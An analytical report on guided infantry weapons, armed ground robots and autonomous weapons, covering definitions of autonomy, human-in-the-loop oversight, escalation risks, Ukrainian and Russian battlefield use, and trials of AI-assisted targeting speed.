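# Guided infantry weapons on autonomous robots: the escalation risks of networked lethal machines

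## What are smart infantry weapons, armed robots and autonomous weapons?

A smart infantry weapon is a weapon small enough for a soldier to carry, with electronics that help find, track or hit the target. Examples include computer-aimed rifles and small guided munitions that correct their course in flight. An armed robot is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft that carries a weapon; land versions are usually called uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). An autonomous weapon system, popularly called a "killer robot" or "kill-bot", is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

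These categories overlap only partly. A smart rifle in a soldier's hands is not a robot, and most armed robots in use today are not autonomous weapons because they need a person at the controls. Worries about escalation centre on systems that combine all three, with a computer-aimed gun mounted on an uncrewed machine and software that can choose what to attack.

### Computer-aimed rifles and small guided munitions

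The best-known early smart rifle came from TrackingPoint, a company in Austin, Texas, that began shipping its guns in May 2013. Its founder, John McHale, had missed a gazelle at about 300 yards on a hunting trip in Tanzania and wanted technology to make up for his lack of skill. A bullet starts to fall as soon as it leaves the barrel, and distance, slope, wind and the tilt of the gun all affect where it lands. Experienced long-range hunters record such factors in logbooks, while TrackingPoint used a small computer in the scope to account for them. A fire-control system uses sensors and a computer to work out where a weapon must point and when it should fire. Tanks and warships had such systems long before rifles did.

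Dara Kerr, a reporter who had picked up a gun only twice before, described the procedure in Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*. Kerr placed a white dot on the target and pressed a button beside the trigger, which "tagged" the target with a mark that stayed on it. The computer worked out the ballistics and displayed crosshairs. Kerr then pulled the trigger and held it, but the gun fired only when Kerr moved the rifle so that the crosshairs met the tag. An unsteady hand could therefore delay the shot but was much less likely to make it miss.

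Kerr hit a target at 250 yards and then another at 750, each on the first attempt. That is remarkable for a novice, though he was at a firing range, with the gun on a bipod on a concrete table and a company guide close by. The guide claimed a tenfold improvement over most trained shooters, but he worked for the company selling the rifle. The company sold the rifles, which weighed up to 20 pounds, to hunters for between $22,500 and $27,500. Its later semi-automatic models cost just under $10,000 and used image recognition to allow for a target's movement, according to Vice's *These New Semi-Automatic Smart Rifles Can Track Targets at 1,500 Feet*. The company's video for these models included a military scenario, and its head of marketing told Vice that the company was in contract talks with the government over the original bolt-action gun. The scope also had its own Wi-Fi so that a companion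 could follow the shot on a tablet, and security researchers later used that connection to interfere with the aim.

The other branch of smart infantry weapons puts the electronics into the projectile. Many of these are loitering munitions, small drones with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a portable example. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, operators flew earlier versions by hand and gave up control only at the final dive. If the radio link failed, the onboard guidance could keep pursuing the target the operator had selected. As with the rifle, a person picks the target and the machine handles the part that demands precision.

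### The engagement cycle

Every attack follows a series of steps called the engagement cycle, which soldiers often call the "kill chain". Official lists vary, but a simple version has six steps: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, aim, fire, and assess the result. The table shows who or what carries out each step when using the TrackingPoint rifle, a remotely operated armed robot, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles.

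| Step | TrackingPoint rifle | Remotely operated robot | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Shooter | Operator, through cameras | Radar and computer |
| Identify | Shooter | Operator | Computer |
| Decide | Shooter, by tagging the target and holding the trigger | Operator | Computer, under the crew's supervision |
| Aim | Computer calculates, shooter moves the gun | Operator steers a motorised mount | Computer |
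| Fire | Computer releases the shot | Operator | Computer |
| Assess | Shooter | Operator | Computer |

A robot carrier's gun usually sits on a remote weapon station, a motorised mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance. The vehicle can take the gun across ground where a soldier would be dangerously exposed and keep it there without needing food or sleep. If the enemy destroys the vehicle, no crew dies.

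*Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that armies have both economic and moral reasons to send machines forward and pull people back. It cites the American F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

Pulling people back creates a new weakness, because most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator who steers them, identifies targets and fires. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link and leave the machine close to useless. An army can accept that loss or have the machine do more of these tasks itself. The link's vulnerability is the main practical pressure towards autonomy, and it would exist even if no general wanted a robot to make decisions about killing.

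A machine can take over much of the cycle without becoming an autonomous weapon. Software can steer the vehicle, scan for movement and keep the gun on a target while a person still chooses what to attack. With a remote weapon, a person decides to fire on a particular target; with an autonomous one, the machine does. That decision is separate from releasing the trigger. TrackingPoint's computer released the trigger, but the shooter had already chosen the target. If an operator switches on a robot and walks away, and an hour later it picks out a figure in a field and shoots, the robot is acting as an autonomous weapon because no human chose that target, even though a human switched it on.

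### The US definition and the three positions of the human

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The usual reference point is therefore the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Its definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

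A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, home in on them and time the shot. By this definition, the TrackingPoint rifle is at most semi-autonomous.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific group", but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not. A robot with orders to shoot any armed person in a valley would thus be selecting its own targets. Just Security raises a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the original decision allows the drones to search for the tanks one by one, or whether each tank they find requires a new decision.

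Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions:

- **In the loop:** a person approves each attack. The Switchblade operator chooses a vehicle, and the munition dives on it.
- **On the loop:** the machine selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. A crew supervising a ship's defence gun in automatic mode is in this position.
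- **Out of the loop:** nobody takes part once the weapon is active. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing among them.

A more recent candidate for the last position is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly carry out the whole cycle without an operator. CSIS says that Russia has come closest to full autonomy aboard a single drone but that no one has fielded it yet. However, the same paper later says Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The Harpy is a more certain example because it targets only radar transmitters, which it can identify by their signals.

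The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These labels are useful, but they can obscure that the Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Under US policy, a robot that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if a soldier is watching it and can stop it.

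An observer also cannot always tell a machine's category by looking at it. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", since they can fly a whole mission by themselves under supervision. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security argues that the choice to let a system act alone matters as much as its technical ability to do so. An army could presumably reverse that choice much faster than it could build a new weapon, and an opponent might not notice.

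The definition also depends on what the weapon does, whatever it is made of. Bondar and Mande want it to cover the orchestration layer, the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons. If that software picks the target and a simple gun robot carries out the order, the autonomy lies in the network, and inspecting the robot alone would not reveal it.

### Older automatic guns

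Guns that fire by themselves have existed for more than forty years. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates the first Phalanx installation to 1980, aboard the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. The gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Navies had little choice but to accept this, because a missile may be seconds from impact. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that designers built such guns to respond faster than humans can. The US military has also adapted the Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

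Sentry guns brought similar technology closer to the infantry. Around 2010, South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a stationary gun that could spot and track people near the border with North Korea. Its manufacturer maintained that it could not fire without a soldier's approval. Israel placed remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence around the same time.

These precedents are only partly reassuring. An object closing on a warship at missile speed is almost certainly a missile, and the gun stays with the ship and a crew who can switch it off. Slower targets are more ambiguous. *Last line of defense*, a page from the Phalanx's maker, RTX, describes a newer version that also takes on helicopters and fast boats, and has control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun engages it. An infantry robot faces this ambiguity all the time. The figure in front of it may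 be a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and the robot may be kilometres from anyone on its own side.

### Escalation, by accident and by misreading

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A single shot across a quiet border may therefore matter more politically than a thousand more shells on an established front. Governments often escalate on purpose, to gain an advantage or send a warning, but autonomous weapons raise more concern about the two unintended kinds of escalation.

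Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a crew bombing the wrong target or a patrol straying over a boundary. An armed robot that mistook a neighbour's border guards for infiltrators and opened fire would be another example. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that one side does not consider escalatory but the other does. A government might replace its border troops with armed robots only to spare the troops' lives, and even if every robot worked perfectly, the neighbour might read the change as preparation for an attack.

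RAND recommends training, clear rules of engagement and firm command to guard against accidents. It also recommends reducing the risk of misreading by having each side learn the other's thresholds and state its own. Better software could prevent some accidents but would do little to ease a neighbour's suspicions.

The RAND study also calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but then warns that faster, longer-ranged and more lethal forces can cross thresholds sooner. The axiom is harder to defend for a weapon that selects its own targets, because it may cross a threshold through an act that no person chose.

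Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that such weapons add to both dangers. They put fewer of a state's own soldiers at risk, which may make leaders more willing to start an operation, and their behaviour in combat is hard to predict. His example is a naval blockade between great powers, so its lessons apply only partly to infantry robots. He also allows that a weapon can act as a tripwire that deters attack if it behaves predictably and the opponent knows exactly what will set it off.

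The wider argument that networked armed robots make escalation more likely rests on four concerns: speed, oversight, accidents and arms racing. At machine speed, robots on both sides could trade fire before any commander understands what started it, which writers on the subject call a "flash war". Military planners see the same speed as a reason for more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes revised US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

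A person can be formally in the loop and still have too little time or information to oversee a weapon properly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens oversight further. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible.

Accidents can result from coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and confusion between operator and machine, all of which the Department of Defense lists among the causes of failure. A fault in software that many robots share could affect all of them.

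Arms racing is the slowest of the four and requires no malfunction. It grows out of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. American officials have reasoned this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

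## How are guns, robots and networks joined, and what do they do in today's wars?

Speed, oversight, accidents and arms racing all depend on what armed robots can do. Most of those in use are fairly simple, with a gun on a motorised mount, a vehicle that carries it, and a radio, satellite or cable link to a person with a screen. Public descriptions usually make it fairly clear who steers them and who fires the gun. How well they fight is harder to establish, because nearly all the accounts come from the armies that use them and the companies that sell them.

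### Putting the gun on the robot

The Israeli company Smart Shooter built its SMASH Hopper remote weapon station around a computerised sight it already sold for ordinary assault rifles. The sight detects possible targets in its camera picture, locks on to one and calculates where the shooter should aim. The Hopper puts the same sight and a rifle on a small turret, which the operator aims with a tablet-style controller. TWZ's *Little Radar-Toting Robotic Gun Vehicle Aims To Protect Squads From Drones* describes a version on a six-wheeled ground robot that also carries a small radar.

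When the Hopper came out, company sources told Lappin (2020), a reporter for the defence publisher Janes, that safety features in its software and hardware let only the operator fire it. But the computer times the shot. According to Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter's AI-guided weapon station* (2026), the operator sets how likely a hit must be, and the system fires only when it calculates that the likelihood has reached that level. The TrackingPoint rifle worked in much the same way.

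The newest model is harder to classify. Smart Shooter's sales brochure *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026) lists automatic scanning and target detection, and an engagement cycle with "Automatic & Manual" modes, but does not explain which decisions the operator makes in automatic mode. Under the US definition, the station is semi-autonomous if its computer only times the shot after the operator has locked on to a target, and autonomous if the computer can also pick the target.

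The Israeli army has used the Hopper for several years and ordered more in 2026. EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter to Supply SMASH Hopper lightweight remote-controlled weapon stations* (2026) carries Smart Shooter's announcement of a May contract worth about 6.7 million shekels, or up to 14.6 million with all its options. EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter to supply additional SMASH Hopper systems* (2026) carries another, for a June contract worth about 5.8 million shekels, or up to 7.4 million. Together the contracts are worth about $7.5 million at most, a small order for an army. The Hopper also fits tripods, masts and light vehicles, and neither announcement gives the number of stations or the share that will go on robots. The company calls its products "combat-proven", but Defence Blog notes that the June announcement gives no precise operational history for the Hopper itself.

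Ukraine's Droid TW, a ground robot with a remotely controlled turret, relies more on a big gun than on clever aiming. It usually carries the Browning M2, a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun that American designers developed at the end of the First World War. According to News Anyway, the research director of DevDroid, which makes the robot, estimated that perhaps 90 percent of the army's Droid TWs have Brownings. The gun weighs 84 pounds without ammunition or a tripod, so soldiers on foot can hardly move it. A robot can take it to places where an infantry team would otherwise have to use a lighter weapon.

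One Droid TW costs between $26,000 and $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025). DevDroid has added software that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators spot people at longer range, as Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes, but the operator still fires the gun.

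Robot dogs with rifles have had more publicity than use. At a US Army trade conference in October 2021, the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a long-range rifle in a pod on its back. The company told Popular Science that a person had to operate both the robot and the weapon manually (*Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*, 2021). Its limited autonomy covered only avoiding obstacles and following a set route. Legs should cope with broken ground better than wheels or tracks, but in 2026 Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, still spoke of four-legged robots on the Ukrainian front as a future development, which he expects to see before humanoid ones (Noone, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

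### Two levels of autonomy

CSIS distinguishes autonomy aboard a single machine from autonomy in the orchestration layer, the software that directs many machines. Given only a goal, a fully autonomous machine would plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. The orchestration layer, among other tasks, keeps drones from colliding and tracks whose drone is where.

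One level can advance without the other. A sophisticated munition, for example, may not connect to any network. CSIS argues that only advances at both levels together would amount to autonomous networked warfare.

Its main example of orchestration is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained applications as units asked for them. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor readings, intelligence from allies and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It also helps units tell friend from foe and streams live video with AI analysis. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of individual drones a month, which it could hardly coordinate without a common system. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another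 system, Glaz/Groza, that civilians developed.

Delta gives people a shared view of the battlefield, but people still decide whether to attack. CSIS expects software like this to take over such decisions eventually, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center is exploring a model that would help drones predict how an enemy might plan an attack.

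### From a drone's camera to a robot's gun

A Droid TW's defence of a road junction in the summer of 2025 shows what the network adds. Officers of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps described it in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Aerial drones continuously watched the area and relayed any Russian movement in real time. Someone, whom the officers did not identify, then confirmed that the movement was a threat. The operator, about 10 kilometres away, received the signal and fired the robot's machine gun. A drone overhead could presumably also show whether the burst had hit anything.

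The robot would have seen much less by itself, because its camera sits close to the ground, where a ditch or a hedge can hide everything beyond it. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a former bomb-disposal technician in the US Marines, describes spending nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. None of the robot's four cameras clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres to piece the scene together. A small drone above the robot solves much of that problem and can also find targets outside the robot's line of sight.

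The network also spreads the decision to fire over more people and machines. At the junction, a drone crew noticed the movement, somebody judged it hostile and a distant operator fired. The operator could probably see the target through the turret's camera, but others had already labelled it a threat. According to Smart Shooter's brochure, other sensors can also send targets directly to a Hopper, and a central command can coordinate several stations. Each handover shifts some of the judgement about what the target is from the person at the trigger to the person or machine that detected it.

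All of this needs working communication links, and Ukrainian crews often have to switch between Starlink satellite terminals, ordinary radio, fibre-optic cables and airborne relays. A cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it. Starlink reaches further, but Rivero reports connections so slow that the video is too poor to fight with. Noone writes that Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage in running ground robots. Much of that advantage depends on a private company's decision, and Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service.

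### The junction, Dobropillya and other combat claims

The Droid TW reportedly defended the junction for 45 days, and the 3rd Army Corps says it stopped every attempted breakthrough without any Ukrainian deaths. The many published accounts rely on a few sources. Mykola Zinkevych (callsign Makar), who commands NC13, the corps' company of armed ground robots, told the story in an interview with DevDroid, which sells the robot. He and the corps have since repeated it to journalists.

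The robot's 45 days were a series of shifts, which makes the feat less extraordinary than the headlines suggest. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot drove to its position each day and withdrew to cover each evening. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) adds that crews maintained and reloaded it every 48 hours, so people were close enough to service it between shifts. Zinkevych says that only the robot was at the position. If so, no gun covered the junction overnight, and only drones could have been watching it.

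Six weeks would still be a long time for a cheap vehicle to survive under constant attack. Kirichenko reports the episode as a claim by Ukrainian officials, and that caution seems right. Rivero, apparently describing the same robot, states as fact that it held a position for over a month. Tollast doubts that such machines can hold territory for long, and compares using them this way to sending in tanks without infantry.

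The evidence is better for the assault near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, because the unit published a video. Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground FPV drones launch assault at Russian position* (2026) reports that the video shows two ground robots with machine guns, supported by explosive drones, attacking two houses where five Russian soldiers were hiding. Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment said that all five died and that no Ukrainian infantry took part. Gwara Media does not name the place, but the details match Noone's account of an attack just north of Dobropillya by two armed ground robots and three aerial drones.

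In *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, Kramarenko reports more details from the commander of the regiment's drone battalion, who said that the Russians had radioed their superiors about machine-gun fire without realising that it came from robots, and that every ground robot returned undamaged. The video supports the basic account of robots firing on the houses, but the claims about the deaths, the intercepted messages and the robots' safe return come only from the regiment. Russia's defence ministry said on 11 July that its drones had destroyed two Ukrainian robots with machine guns, but it placed them in the Orikhiv sector, in a different region, so this may well have been another fight.

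An attack without infantry still needs many soldiers. Operators controlled all five machines at Dobropillya, and CSIS estimates that even a single small attack drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides on the strike. Using robots kept the operators out of Russian rifle range, a large benefit, but they were still taking part in the war.

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, announced in April 2026 that uncrewed machines alone had captured an enemy position for the first time. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by CNN's Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, includes Zinkevych's account of such an operation in the summer of 2025, which he said ended with two Russians surrendering to ground robots and drones without a shot being fired. The article says the claim to be the first is hard to corroborate. The surrender is quite believable. 404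 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* cites plentiful footage of Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones, and a Ukrainian programme that lets them arrange it in advance by text message.

Russian channels say that Russian drones stopped a much larger attack, by 28 Ukrainian ground robots, near Lyman on about 28 October 2026. Most of the robots reportedly carried grenade launchers and the rest explosive charges. By 6 November Ukraine's command had not confirmed this account, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). Russia would obviously want to advertise such a result, and Ukraine to keep quiet about it. If the account is accurate, cheap aerial drones defeated one of the largest robot assaults publicly described.

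It is also uncertain whether armed robots have fought each other yet. In a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, Major Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands a Ukrainian ground-robot battalion, says that "robot wars are already happening". But in the same report, DevDroid's chief executive says that his robots will meet Russian ones "sooner or later", which suggests they have not done so yet. In May 2026 the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska was still expecting the first such encounter. People on both sides would still make the decisions in a fight between remotely controlled robots, so it would be poor evidence of how a flash war would unfold.

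### Supply runs, purchases and losses

Most ground robots in Ukraine carry food, ammunition and wounded soldiers. Drones now make any movement within about 20 kilometres of the front dangerous, and a low, slow robot is harder to spot than a truck. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, ground robots handle 70 or 80 percent of front-line logistics, depending on the account.

The more than 22,000 missions in three months that Zelensky reported in April 2026 were therefore mainly deliveries. News Anyway cites a separate count of about 21,500 for the first quarter. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded a rise from 7,511 missions in January to 16,676 in June and 31,398 in October, according to Gwara Media and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

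Units log each successful mission in Delta and earn points that they can spend on equipment. The monthly totals are therefore based on records and not just a politician's estimate, but the points also give units a reason to log as many missions as they can. The totals do not show how often a robot fired a weapon, so their growth is weak evidence of growth in robot combat.

The purchase figures are also hard to reconcile. In April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year. News Anyway calls that more than double the total for 2025. But Rivero writes that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, and 25,000 is less than double that. The ministry may have counted only its own contracts, while units also get robots in other ways. Nor have all contracted robots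 necessarily been delivered. Noone put Ukraine's fleet at "several thousands" in September, which would suggest slow deliveries, heavy losses or both.

A minority of these machines will have guns. The director of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, with at least 10 to 15 percent of them armed. That would mean at least 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, though the forecast comes from a company that sells them. Robots built for transport can also be armed. The six-wheeled vehicle in Smart Shooter's display was designed to carry loads, but it has also appeared with a heavy machine gun. A neighbouring state counting another army's supply robots might reasonably wonder how many could be fitted with weapons.

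Russia has similar machines. Its Kuryer can carry a heavy machine gun or a flamethrower, according to Russian media, and its Lyagushka, or "Frog", drives explosives into Ukrainian positions. Nobody outside Russia seems to know how many of these robots Russia has. The available figures for its losses come from Ukraine, and they conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares that figure with the Ukrainian General Staff's running total, which is lower, at 3,213, even though it covers the whole period since 2022. The higher figure may include robots that Russia later repaired, or two parts of the Ukrainian military may count differently.

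Ukrainian soldiers' less flattering reports about robots are probably more reliable, since soldiers have little to gain from making them. The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026) cites one battalion's report that robots sent to evacuate the wounded failed to reach them in four out of five cases. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that four out of five robots fail to reach their destination "in some conditions". It blames Russian drones and rough terrain. Both figures may come from the same remark, and neither is an average for the whole front.

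Other evidence suggests that evacuation by robot is rare and difficult. Ground robots carry out at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes Russian drones and artillery targeting evacuation robots. Some evacuations still succeed. Rivero describes a robot that carried a wounded soldier out of Russian-held territory in an armoured capsule, through repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast.

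Armed robots must face many of the same obstacles on the way to an enemy trench as the robots that so often fail to reach wounded soldiers. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that, for the foreseeable future, ground robots will matter most in supporting roles. Infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheeled and tracked robots cannot, and soldiers are still needed to clear buildings. Ukrainian commanders are more ambitious. Zinkevych wants drones and robots to replace a third of the infantry in 2026, and his corps commander has spoken of eventually reaching 80 percent.

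### How autonomous are they?

Ukrainian officers consistently say that a person decides when a ground robot fires. The deputy commander of a tank battalion, callsign Afghan, told the BBC that modern ground robots can move by themselves and detect the enemy, but the operator decides whether to shoot. He said many of the limits on their autonomy are self-imposed, for reasons of ethics and humanitarian law, because a robot could attack a civilian or the wrong person. Zinkevych doubts a machine could reliably tell friend from foe.

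RAND, assessing from outside, agrees with them and describes most ground robots as remotely operated, with autonomy for particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Driving is also a serious obstacle to autonomy. A robot at the front has no lane markings or traffic laws to follow, as a self-driving taxi does, and has to cross mud and craters that may not have been there the day before.

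Ground robots have become better at driving themselves. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard regiment said that one of its robots had travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. The robot followed a three-dimensional model of the route, which soldiers had made beforehand with a laser scanner, and it did not choose anything to attack. UA.News made the trip sound more dramatic than it was by calling it the world's first combat mission by a ground robot with AI.

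Some manufacturers want to go further. DevDroid is working on a function to bring a robot home if it loses contact with its operator. Later it wants robots that can travel to a location by themselves, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them if necessary and return. If no operator chose the targets, that would cross the line that Zinkevych and Afghan draw. For now, Ukraine's restraint on the ground reflects both what its soldiers consider acceptable and the limits of the machines, and those limits are changing.

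Autonomy is further along in aerial drones than in ground robots, since the sky has fewer obstacles, but sources disagree about how far it has come. Noone writes that full autonomy is increasingly common among the drones of both sides. CSIS contradicts itself, saying first that no one has fielded full autonomy on a single machine and later that Russia has.

Differing definitions explain part of the conflict between the two CSIS statements. CSIS expects a fully autonomous machine to handle the whole mission, including the route and the method of attack. The Pentagon's definition depends only on who selects and engages the target. Suppose a crew chooses an area and launches a drone towards it, and the drone then finds and dives on a truck that no person picked. The drone would fall short of the CSIS standard but would clearly be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's. If Russia has drones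 like that, both CSIS statements are roughly true. CSIS's wording is still inconsistent, because it calls the V2U, its leading Russian example, "fully autonomous" immediately after saying that nobody has fielded such a machine.

CSIS makes the cautious statement to dismiss marketing hype, and the bolder one to urge the United States to start experimenting sooner. The cautious statement is probably the better guide to the technology. For the risk of escalation, however, the Pentagon's lower threshold matters more, because a drone can attack something nobody meant it to attack without planning its own route.

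The V2U may already have crossed that lower threshold. But the description of it as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and CSIS cites no strike in which a V2U chose its own target. A wrecked drone's computer and camera can show what it was capable of, but they are much less likely to show whether its crew had marked a target before launch or was still watching through the camera at the end.

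The same difficulty surrounds the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that the Tripoli government's forces had used drones and loitering munitions against retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had for the first time decided on its own to kill a person.

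The panel's report did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said afterwards that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, and how the drone is meant to work does not prove how a crew in Libya used it. A weapon with an autonomous mode was probably on the battlefield, but the evidence does not show that anyone had switched that mode on. Settling the question would take the drone's records or testimony from the people who launched it.

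## How much does removing human approval speed up a fight?

If Ukraine's soldiers let their robots fire without human approval, each attack would be shorter by the time a person now spends approving it. For a robot gun, that may be only a few seconds. Whether those seconds matter depends on how long the rest of the engagement cycle takes and whether the enemy can act in that time.

### Where the time goes

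Firing a single shot can take several steps. Breaking Defense (2020) describes how a tank commander can swing the turret towards a target, but the gunner has to put the crosshairs on it, choose between the cannon and the machine gun, enter the type of ammunition into the ballistic computer, measure the distance with a laser and fire. A well-trained crew does all this in seconds.

The US Army designed an experimental system called ATLAS to engage targets faster. ATLAS detected targets and recommended how to engage them, and the operator could accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, adjust the settings or break off. According to a demonstration video described in C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), an operator could engage three targets in the time it then took to engage one. Army officials declined to say how much faster the system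 actually was. If the video was right, ATLAS could cut the time per target by two-thirds with a person still firing every shot.

Passing a target from the unit that finds it to the unit that shoots can take much longer than aiming. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports on Project Convergence, a series of US Army trials of networked weapons. Alex Miller, an Army adviser, said that some processes had shrunk from minutes to seconds, and that data reached weapons crews about a hundred times faster than in the first trial in 2020. He partly credited simpler procedures. The Army had stopped over-classifying information, so soldiers could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person, and it had replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board. These changes removed a person from data handling, but Miller did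 not say that anyone had given up the decision to fire.

The US Air Force has published more precise figures, though they concern air operations planners, not infantry. In its DASH 2 trial in the summer of 2025, crews and software both chose weapons for a series of targets. The software took about 8 seconds to propose ten options, while the crews took 16 minutes to propose three, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it proposed infrared-guided weapons when cloud would have blinded them.

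The official account is more favorable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software produced 30 times as many options as the human teams and was about as accurate. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, though the article says a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. These claims can all be true if the human teams also made many mistakes.

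The next trial, DASH 3, suggests that they did. People took about 19 minutes to draw up whole plans of action, while software took less than one. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of people's. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best software against typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had led the software to make mistakes in DASH 2, so staff added its effects by hand.

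People kept the final decision in both trials, so the results measure faster planning and provide little evidence about the effect of removing approval. They do show why armies may come to want to remove it. If a commander needs 30 seconds to check and approve a plan that took 16 minutes to produce, approval is 3 percent of the total time, and there is little reason to cut it. If planning takes 8 seconds, approval is almost 80 percent. Approval still takes 30 seconds, but it is now the obvious step to speed up, and a hurried commander may judge worse.

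Software cannot remove other delays. A rifle-calibre bullet needs more than a second to travel 800 metres, and a howitzer shell can be in the air for a minute. A ground robot averaging 10 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover a kilometre. Better navigation can spare it wrong turns, but mud will still slow it down. Fog may hide a target all morning. An enemy soldier can stay behind a wall for as long as he likes, even if a gun could shoot him as soon as he stood up.

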